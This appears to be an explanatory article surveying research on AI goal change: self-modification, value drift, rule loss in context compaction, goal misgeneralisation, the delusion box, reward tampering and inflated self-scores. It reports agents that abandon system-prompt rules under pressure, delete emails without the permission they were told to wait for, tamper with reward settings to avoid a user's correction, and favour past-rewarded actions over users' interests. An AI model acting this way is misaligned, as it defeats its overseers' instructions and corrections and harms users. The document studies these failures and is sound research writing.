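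The rival can read the delivery robot's code. It sees that the delivery robot scores 5 for giving in and 2 for refusing, so it makes the threat and the delivery robot gives in. The delivery robot could instead install a utility function that subtracts 4 for giving in to threats. Giving in would then score 1, less than the 2 for refusing. The rival would read this and not make the threat, so the delivery robot would get a trip worth 8 by its original function. In a realistic calculation, the change is therefore better, because it leads to 8 instead of 5.

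If the rival still makes the threat with probability *q*, the change is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 8 − 6*q*, which is more than 5 as long as *q* is below one half. But if the rival can't read the code, it has no reason to behave differently after the change. It makes the same threat, and the delivery robot refuses and gets 2.

Two agents might also agree to change their goals as part of a bargain. Suppose two firms' delivery robots compete for one charger and lose so much time that each gets a utility of 4. If both adopted a utility function that counted the two firms' deliveries equally, they would take turns, and each would get 6 by its old function. But a robot that changed alone would keep giving way to the other and might get only 2. Each therefore needs to check that the other has really changed, which again depends on reading the other's code.

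In these examples, the agent changes its goal in order to commit itself. The delivery robot could get the same protection from a fixed rule never to give in, without changing its utility function. The examples therefore don't show that agents tend to tire of their goals, and the change is a success by the standard of the old ones. But it may be hard to reverse. After the rival has gone, the robot will still use a utility function that includes the penalty to judge any proposal to remove it. If its definition of a threat is too broad, it may refuse to move when the caretaker gives it a warning.

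An agent would also change its utility function if the function assigned enough utility to the change. For example, a designer could give a robot a function that assigns utility only to the hours in which the robot stores a different function. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that utility functions depend only on what happens in the world, not on self-modifications.

### Whisky and gold

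An agent in these models knows which of its actions will modify it, but a real agent may have to learn this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a simple version of this problem called "whisky and gold". The agent has to cross a grid to reach a gold coin. A flask of whisky lies on the way, and drinking it earns a small reward. But the whisky also raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it then acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. A well-behaved agent learns to walk around the flask.

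The whisky changes the agent's policy but not its reward, so the environment tests whether an agent accounts for how it will behave after a modification, not whether it protects its goals.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that an agent may value the whisky as though, after drinking, it would still follow the best policy and go straight to the coin, although its high exploration rate makes this very unlikely. Q-learning can make this mistake because it calculates values as if the agent will make the best choices from then on, while SARSA avoids it.

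Suppose the coin is worth 50, the whisky is worth 5, and each step subtracts 1. The way through the whisky takes 6 steps and the way around it takes 8, but an agent that drinks the whisky wanders and takes 40 steps instead of 6. Ignoring discounting and ordinary exploration, Q-learning assigns drinking a value of 5 + 50 − 6 = 49 and walking around a value of 50 − 8 = 42, so a Q-learning agent drinks. SARSA assigns drinking a value of 5 + 50 − 40 = 15, so a SARSA agent walks around. In this example, the Q-learning agent resembles the ignorant agent and the SARSA agent resembles the realistic one.

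DeepMind tested two leading algorithms of the time in the gridworlds: A2C, an actor–critic method, and Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. *Specifying AI safety problems* reports that both performed poorly, which it calls unsurprising because neither was designed to solve these problems. The failures it describes come from other environments, so they don't show how either algorithm handles self-modification.

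*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a smaller grid, four squares by two instead of six by three, to make training easier. After the agent drinks the whisky, a random action replaces its chosen one 90 per cent of the time, whereas in the earlier version the whisky changed a setting inside the agent. Wandering reduces the agent's reward less in a small grid, so to compensate, the random actions tend to lead away from the coin.

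With this change, the result can depend on which action the learner records. If it records the action it chose, it will find that heading for the coin usually fails after a drink, so even Q-learning will lower its estimate for the whisky. If it records the action that took place, each action still works as well as before, so Q-learning can make the same mistake.

Two papers from 2026 reuse the whisky and gold environment. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives the agent a written description that calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random actions. The neutral label is a sensible precaution, since a language model might otherwise avoid whisky because of associations with drinking in its training data. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes the environment among its tests, and the desired behaviour is again to avoid the whisky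 and reach the goal reliably.

An agent that learns over many episodes can drink the whisky, do badly and avoid the flask next time. It can recognise the mistake because its reward function stays the same. The chess agent that sets its utility to a constant 1 cannot recognise its mistake, because its new function gives every outcome the same value.

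## Value drift

A realistic agent rejects a harmful utility function because it can foresee the results. This protects it only from changes that it decides whether to make. Value drift happens without anyone deciding on it, so the agent has no chance to refuse it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the delivery robot comes to prefer the loading bay after several weeks of good trips through it. If its estimate for that route has risen to match the rewards, it has learned something, and it will return to the corridor if builders start to block the loading bay. If it still uses the loading bay after hundreds of late deliveries, its values have probably drifted, and it now values the route for its own sake.

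Designers who install a learning rule that lets new things become valuable in themselves are not choosing whatever the robot ends up valuing, because the rule has no target. A rule that corrects estimates does have one, which is the reward that actually follows.

In another case, the robot starts to count parts left in the annex as delivered. If the mechanics have moved into the annex, and the owner wanted parts to go wherever the mechanics work, the robot has learned a fact. But if it has merged the two rooms only because they look alike to its camera, its values have drifted, because changing a concept in the utility function can change how the robot ranks outcomes.

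Finally, suppose a language model runs the robot under the instruction "bring parts before noon, and never enter the goods lift when somebody is in it". During a long shift, the software summarises the robot's records and keeps only "bring parts before noon". The robot now prefers sharing the lift to arriving late. The agent as a whole has drifted, although its language model is unchanged, because the robot learned nothing about lifts or people and nobody chose to drop the rule. The same change would not be drift if the foreman had deleted the clause or the robot had deliberately rewritten its instructions.

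### Four ways for goals to change

Herd and colleagues classify changes in an agent's effective goals by what changes and by whether the agent changes it on purpose.

| What changes | Through learning | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | Motivation drift: the robot comes to value the scanner's beep | Motivation hacking: the robot edits its reward system so that resting scores 100 |
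| How the agent interprets the world | Representation drift: the robot comes to treat the annex as the workshop | Representation hacking: the robot simulates a workshop and counts deliveries made there |

Only the changes in the middle column are drift. Herd and colleagues argue that preventing one of them tends to make the other worse.

### How a means becomes an end

Motivation drift begins with something that predicts reward. In the delivery robot, it could happen like this:

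1. The scanner beeps at every delivery, and a reward of 100 follows.
2. The robot learns that the beep predicts the reward.
3. A learning rule gives the beep a reward of its own, say 20.
4. The beep now reinforces whatever the robot did just before it, whether or not a delivery was of any use.

The owner then moves the repair work to another building, where the scanner is silent. She sets the reward for the old bench to 0 and the reward for the new one to 15. An ordinary learner switches to the new bench once its estimates adjust. For the robot that values the beep, the old bench is worth 20 and the new one 15, so it keeps going to the old one. The beep has become a proxy that it pursues instead of useful deliveries. The beep's value would fade if the learning rule removed value as readily as it added it, but a rule that is slow to remove value could leave the robot with this goal for a long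 time.

Herd and colleagues consider the human version of this process a useful shortcut but a dangerous one to copy, because it leads people to pursue wealth or collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

The obvious remedy is to keep the agent's goals fixed and never let a predictor of reward become a goal. The robot would then have to follow the whole chain of predictions at each decision, from the beep to the delivery to the reward of 0, as a model-based agent does. The designer would also have to define the goal precisely enough that its meaning stays the same whatever the agent later learns.

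### How a fixed goal acquires a new meaning

Herd and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four others. The definition is simple, but the machine might misapply it after learning about quarks and deeper levels of physics. A goal such as human happiness is much harder to specify, because nobody has a physical description of it. An agent might first make people happy in ordinary ways and later conclude that forcing heroin on them fits its concept of happiness better.

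People have some protection against losing a value when they lose the belief that justified it. A Christian who loses her faith may still want to help the poor, although she once did it to follow God's word. Herd and colleagues suggest that helping has become valuable to her in its own right. The same process causes motivation drift.

Richard Loosemore makes a related proposal, to spread an agent's motivation over many concepts. If a robot's whole score of 10 depends on one concept, reinterpreting that concept can change the whole score. If the score depends on twenty concepts worth 0.5 each, reinterpreting one changes it by at most 0.5. But if the agent acquires its values by association, as people do, all twenty can still drift.

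A designer might instead tell the agent to check with people before doing anything they might not like. Herd and colleagues recommend such checks but point out that the agent also has to interpret "might not like". They lean towards a motivation system modelled on the human one, though they concede that it is more open to deliberate hacking. They base their case on reasoning and human psychology, and present it as uncertain.

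### Carrying a utility function into a new world model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looks for a systematic way to preserve an agent's goal when the agent changes its ontology, which is its model of what exists and how those things behave. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything, and it can't plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

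Defining utility by what the sensors report would avoid the crisis, since the possible reports stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room itself, and the sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

His own method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, and φ(*old* | *new*) is the probability with which a new state corresponds to an old one, the translated utility is

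*U*′(*new*) = Σ over old states of φ(*old* | *new*) *U*(*old*).

To find φ, the method looks for the translation that lets the two models imitate each other most closely. It also needs a translation in the other direction, here called ψ. For each action, a table *T* gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a table *A* gives the probabilities of what the agent will sense in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the following should hold as nearly as possible:

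- *T*₁ ≈ ψ*T*₀φ and *T*₀ ≈ φ*T*₁ψ, for every action
- *A*₁ ≈ *A*₀φ and *A*₀ ≈ *A*₁ψ

The expression ψ*T*₀φ means that the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the action's effect in those terms, and translates the prediction back. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A program searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total divergence.

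In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the translation the program found. The last column applies this translation to a different utility function, which assigned the four old cells utilities of 0, 2, 6 and 10.

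| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the old cells scored 0, 2, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent should go to the new right end. De Blanc finds this answer the most natural, but he admits it is also somewhat plausible that the agent should stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. The program selects the end cell because it looks the same as the old end cell and the agent can't move any further right from it.

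De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and only if the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It is also too slow for large models. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several translations, and he reports the best result of ten runs.

A faster search would not settle every question about the goal. The method matches states by how they behave and ignores their names. Suppose the delivery robot's old model had one workshop, and its new model has a workshop and an annex that look the same and lie on the same route. Both would probably match the old workshop, so the robot would count parts left in either as delivered. Whether it should depends on why the owner wanted parts in the workshop, and neither model contains that information.

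De Blanc suggests that a programmer could define the utility function for one model and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, as Dewey's agent does, and finding out which model was correct would be ordinary learning. The agent's values could still drift if it arrived at a model that was not included in the translation.

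### Coding agents under pressure

An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal as text, so researchers can test whether its actions keep following that text. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another. The rule was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. Each agent then worked through twelve programming tasks in random order.

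The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values. In each run, the model had a rule favouring one side of a pair. In half of the runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. They ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a mandatory notice about an external audit. After each task, a program checked whether the new code broke the rule. The researchers ran each model ten times per rule with the comments and ten times without, for a total of 360 runs.

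| Value pair | Opposing rules | Violations under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send raw user records, or anonymise them all | GPT-5 mini went from no violations of the raw-records rule to nearly complete violation. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way. |
| Convenience and security | Write test passwords into the code, or keep them out | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly refused to write passwords into the code. The models rarely broke the security rule. |
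| Efficiency and security | Trust an earlier login check, or repeat the check | GPT-5 mini broke the efficiency rule in every run by the ninth task. The other two models showed little drift. |

Saebo and colleagues call the drift asymmetric because GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned rules that opposed privacy or security much more readily than rules that supported them. Violations also tended to increase as the tasks went on, especially under pressure. The direction of the asymmetry was different for Grok Code Fast 1.

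Some of the violations may have been mistakes. A second language model reviewed the code for signs that the agent had broken the rule on purpose. This review confirmed the efficiency result, with intentional violations rising from none at the start to 100 per cent by the ninth task. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 had also broken the password rule increasingly often without pressure, but the reviewer did not find those violations intentional.

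To the code's owner, an agent that gradually stops following instructions has drifted, but the values GPT-5 mini acquired in training may have stayed the same and outweighed the rule as arguments against it accumulated. The comments also gave the agents information about what the owner might want. An agent that reads that auditors have objected to raw records could reasonably conclude that the owner no longer wants them sent. The experiment can't fully separate this change in belief from a change in priorities. All three value pairs also involve privacy or security, so the result may not extend to other choices, such as between readable code and fast code.

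### Goals that persist after the instructions change

The share-trading simulation of Arike and colleagues includes a more direct test of whether a means can become an end. They measure drift by comparing an agent under pressure with the same agent without pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that fit its goal and the pressured agent puts in 60 per cent, the drift score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, agents told to maximise profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Stating the goal more emphatically reduced drift significantly for every model.

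In the goal-switching test, the instructions made profit a temporary means to a later environmental goal. Once the fund had grown large enough, the agent had to buy low-emission shares and sell the rest. Models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Models failed to sell old shares more often than they bought new ones that didn't fit the goal.

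Arike and colleagues found signs that this apparent motivation drift has a simpler cause. The agents seem partly to have continued whatever pattern their record contained. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, the agents became worse at returning to the goal as the number of random replies grew. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

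Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. All showed almost no drift over 30 quarters under the original kind of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the instructed goal. In longer goal-switching tests, several models invested new money correctly but kept the shares they already held.

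Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters and left the rest of the record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal. The models that kept pursuing profit may have missed the edit or given more weight to their past behaviour, and the test doesn't show which.

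Recovery from drift also varies with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from an inherited record of drift. Results were better than in share trading, but the reason is unclear because the emergency room task had both simpler choices and different values.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record approaches that limit, the software usually has a model write a summary, which then replaces the record. Engineers call this compaction. If a rule appears only in the record, the agent loses it unless the summary repeats it.

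*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules through repeated compactions. The agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it or using the internet, and their version had to be original. The prompt for each compaction summary included an explicit instruction to state constraints that should persist.

| Compaction | Average number of the three rules missing |
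|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

Nothing in this process restores what an earlier step lost, so losses can build up, as small errors of choice can when an agent rewrites itself. The size of the loss differed widely between models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. Models also compacted their records at different rates, so the later averages come from a different mix of runs, which may account for part of the increase.

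Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but about 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the purpose of its work from its files, but the files may not show what it was told not to do. For two of the models, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores, so good scores don't show that an agent still has its rules.

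A missing rule doesn't necessarily lead to a violation. In the rebuilding tasks, cheating started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it began. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of an effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until it had permission. The agent deleted no emails without permission before compaction, but did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary kept the instruction to wait for permission in 25 sessions, and the agent violated it in 2 of them. It deleted emails without permission in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the instruction out.

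When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which conflicted with the constraint.

Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in long conversations and found that the summarising methods they tested kept only 17 per cent of them on average. This is far below the 81 per cent in real coding sessions, but the tests differed. The planted instructions usually appeared once, at the start of a record of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and two of the methods used no language model to write a summary. Keeping a separate list of the user's constraints and attaching it to each summary raised retention above 90 per cent.

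*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports no violations when agents had either the full record or a summary that preserved their constraints. When the summary omitted the constraints, agents overstepped their authority in 87 per cent of cases.

Some agents also keep a memory from one session to the next and revise it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated summarising could gradually distort stored facts, and how an agent could come to rely on poor working methods. It proposes checking each revision for consistency before the agent stores it. The paper offers a design and a classification of risks, but doesn't show how often such distortion occurs.

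### Changed values or changed behaviour

These studies can be read as showing that the agents' behaviour changed while their values stayed the same. Nobody retrained the language models during the tests, so they kept the dispositions they had acquired in training. A summary that preserved the rules prevented violations, and some models drifted because they had inherited another model's record. On this reading, the agents were working from incomplete instructions or copying a misleading example. Arike and colleagues measure only what agents do and take no position on whether their values changed.

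On the other reading, the agent includes its instructions and records. If losing a sentence from these makes the agent prefer an outcome it would have rejected an hour earlier, something that ranks its outcomes has changed. The agents' descriptions of their goals also fit this reading. In the hardest version of the share-trading test, GPT-4o mini named a goal at odds with its instructions in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These descriptions are weak evidence, however, because a model that continues the pattern in its record might also describe a goal that matches that pattern.

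*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) presented the same value conflicts to four models as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. A model's priorities could differ sharply between the two formats, which casts doubt on the assumption that a model has one set of values that can be compared over time. A researcher who measures values by questionnaire before a long task and by actions afterwards might therefore mistake a difference in format for drift.

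The evidence for drift in the whole agent during a session is stronger than the evidence for a change in the model's own values. A stronger test would be to restore a drifted agent's original instructions, remove the record of the session and give the agent a new task. If its old priorities returned, the drift had depended on the record. If they didn't, something that the reset left in place must have changed, such as the agent's long-term memory or, if training had continued, the model itself.

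## Goal substitution

Goal substitution concerns what the agent ends up pursuing, unlike value drift, which concerns how a change comes about. Substitution can happen even if the designers wrote the objective correctly and nobody has altered it since.

Suppose delivery robots in three factories have started carrying loose barcode labels to the scanner and leaving the parts in the storeroom. In the first factory, the cause is the robot's training, where every part had a bright label and fetching labels earned as much as fetching parts. In the second, the cause is the signal. The scanner gives 100 for a label alone, and the robot acts to get the 100. In the third, the cause is experience in use. The robot once brought a label without its part, the foreman happened to give it five stars, and its memory now links labels with high ratings.

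An owner can tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time. She can erase everything the robot has recorded since it entered service, or correct the scanner so that it gives a reward only for a real part.

| Source of the substitution | After she erases the record | After she corrects the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Still fetches labels | Still fetches labels |
| Signal | Still fetches labels, perhaps after rediscovering the trick | Returns to parts once it knows |
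| Experience in use | Returns to parts | Still fetches labels until its ratings fall |

The robot has to find out about the new scanner without being retrained, because retraining could fix any of the three. The test also assumes that the record contains everything the robot learned in service. If the software has also been adjusting the robot's neural network during that time, clearing the record won't return the robot to its factory state.

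### Goals that fit only the training cases

Researchers call substitution in training "goal misgeneralisation". The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A collision or the 1,000-step time limit ends the level.

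Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and generally ignored the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every level, so the agents could not learn from the reward which one their designers meant.

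An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so counting coins can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding obstacles better. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

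An agent that was merely confused by the new levels would also miss the coin, so Langosco and colleagues count a failure as misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little reward and its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions to its surroundings. They checked this definition on rule-generated paths through a small grid. The calculated probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and becomes impractical in large environments.

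The CoinRun agents were actor–critic learners, like the pole balancer, and their two parts had learned different proxies. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. The agents therefore had no single goal, since the actor favoured moving right and the critic favoured being near the wall.

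The proxy can also be a colour or a subgoal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. The training reward never had to distinguish colour from shape, so neither choice was a mistake by that standard. In a different maze, an agent that earned reward by opening chests with keys went on collecting keys it had no use for, so the subgoal had become an end.

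### How much variety an agent needs

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. No fixed amount of variety is enough for every task, and a designer can vary only the features she thinks of.

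*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective, which is ordinarily to maximize average reward. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is at the end of all but one of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs right and misses that one coin averages 9.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may never correct this behavior.

Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. For the agent that runs right, the regret is 0 in 999 levels and 10 in the remaining one. Minimax training tries to minimise the agent's highest expected regret, whichever levels it faces, so that single level counts heavily. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately achieves minimax regret. In its grid-world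 experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training on random levels, although they didn't always find the minimax policy. The designer still has to provide some level in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues showed their agent 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their algorithm used these levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the right one, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the algorithm is proprietary.

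### The delusion box

An agent that learned the intended reward perfectly might still find a way to get it without doing the task. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models this with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace the incoming signals with any others.

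A reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives a probability *P* to the existence of such a box, and expects an average reward of *r* from honest work in a world that has one. The box option is then worth at least *P* × 1. Honest work is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

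The agent needs to be more than two-thirds sure if honest work earns 0.5, and more than about 91% sure if it earns 0.9. The formula is biased towards honest work because it assumes that honest work earns full reward in every world without a box and that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. A real agent of this kind might try to use the box when it is less sure.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. The first has the goal of seeing certain observations, so it uses the box, which can produce them faster than the world can. The second tries to predict its own inputs, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Hibbard notes that the arguments about the agents that use the box are not complete proofs,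 despite their formal style.

A deluded agent may still be harmful. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code, they found a simplified case in which the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The delusion box already guarantees the maximum reward, so only damage to the agent can reduce it. The hedonistic agent that rewrites its utility function ends up in a similar position. A Gödel machine's need for proof would not stop it from using the box, because the box does increase the reward the machine observes.

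### Tampering with the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. The agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can falsify the information that the program receives.

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. The reward function has a setting of +1 or −1 for each type of object, and by mistake it starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user standing along the agent's path corrects both settings if the agent passes. The agent can also flip a setting itself by stepping on a particular square.

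A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to observe, each calculated by the reward function in force at that moment. It therefore sets both objects to +1, collects everything and avoids correction. Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. The agent predicts the future states *S* but scores all of them with the function it has now. If Θ stands for the settings and *k* for the present step, the two sums are

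- Standard: *R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …
- Current-reward: *R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Flipping a setting changes Θₖ₊₁ and all later terms. Those terms appear in the standard sum but not in the current-reward sum, so under the current-reward sum the agent can't raise its score just by making the function return higher rewards. It also can't change Θₖ, which was fixed before it chose its action.

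The agent may still care about future settings, because they will determine what it does later. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that plan as though their present function will always determine their actions. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can push all three into the goal area. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished.

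| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Reward by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both objects to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, foresees its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-reward, ignores changes to its function | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent with foresight is the realistic agent from the earlier theorem on self-modification. It has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it still has an incentive to preserve its function, which in this case is the wrong one. The agent without foresight accepts the correction because it does not consider how the correction will change its later actions. For the same reason, it does not protect a good function from accidents.

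### The incentives that remain

The argument needs much the same assumptions as the theorem on self-modification. The reward function must not affect the world directly, as it can when other agents can read it, and it must not score its own future settings. For an agent with foresight, the function must also reveal nothing about what will happen next. Such an agent may make a change to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful.

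False input is a separate problem, because a reward function can score only the input it receives, even if the function never changes. In another version of the grid, the agent sees four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. Reward depends on the diamonds visible in the goal area. A standard agent's best policy is to cover all four squares with pictures and then go to the goal area. Using the present reward function to score the future doesn't prevent this, because that function also counts the pictures.

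Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's remedy of calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera images. An agent that has stuck the pictures over its camera can still remember that the diamond is somewhere else. But the reward function then has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that the part has arrived and represents this as (0.9, 0.1), but after an update its world model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would now favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent improvements to its own world model.

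An agent that learns the intended reward from what people tell it, as Dewey's does, may have an incentive to seek more evidence even if it can't gain by changing the evidence. Everitt and colleagues mention the possibility that it would forcefully interrogate the user. None of these designs helps when an agent can exploit a badly written reward function without tampering.

### Scores that agents give themselves

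Agents built on language models often keep a memory of past tasks, each with a score for how well the attempt went. When no correct answer is available, the agent or a similar model usually supplies the score. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) treats these scores as a reward signal because they affect which attempts the agent trusts and imitates.

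They define a memory's bias as its score minus its true worth. In the memories they studied, wrong answers tended to get scores that were too high, and the most overrated ones also had the most influence later. This can happen even if the agent retrieves memories only by their similarity to the new task. For example, if an agent gives a weight of 0.2 to a memory with a score of 0 and 0.6 to one with a score of 0.8, a wrong answer that deserves 0 but gets 0.8 has three times the influence it should.

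On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, an agent got 52.4 per cent right without memory, 54.0 per cent with self-graded memory, and 56.9 per cent with a correction for inflated scores. Even memory with flawed scores was better than none in this test. Asadolahi and colleagues found that a more capable grader didn't fix the inflated scores in the memories they examined, because its mistakes tended to coincide with the original ones. They prove that a correction works only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's own. Running a program to see whether it works can provide evidence that is independent enough.

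In this case, the agent makes ordinary grading mistakes and learns from the incorrect scores, without tampering with its signal. It can therefore come to favour answers that look right to its grader. Correcting the scores should weaken that preference.

### Ratings that agents remember

User ratings can have a similar effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a record of successful actions would lead language models to act against the people they were supposed to serve. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In customer service, for example, a history that linked refunds with high ratings could lead an agent to offer a refund to somebody who had not asked for one.

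The researchers gave these cases to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model and a person judged the replies. Leading models chose what had worked in the past, at the expense of users or the business, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the history, no model did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. In one medical case, where reassurance had worked in the agent's history, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

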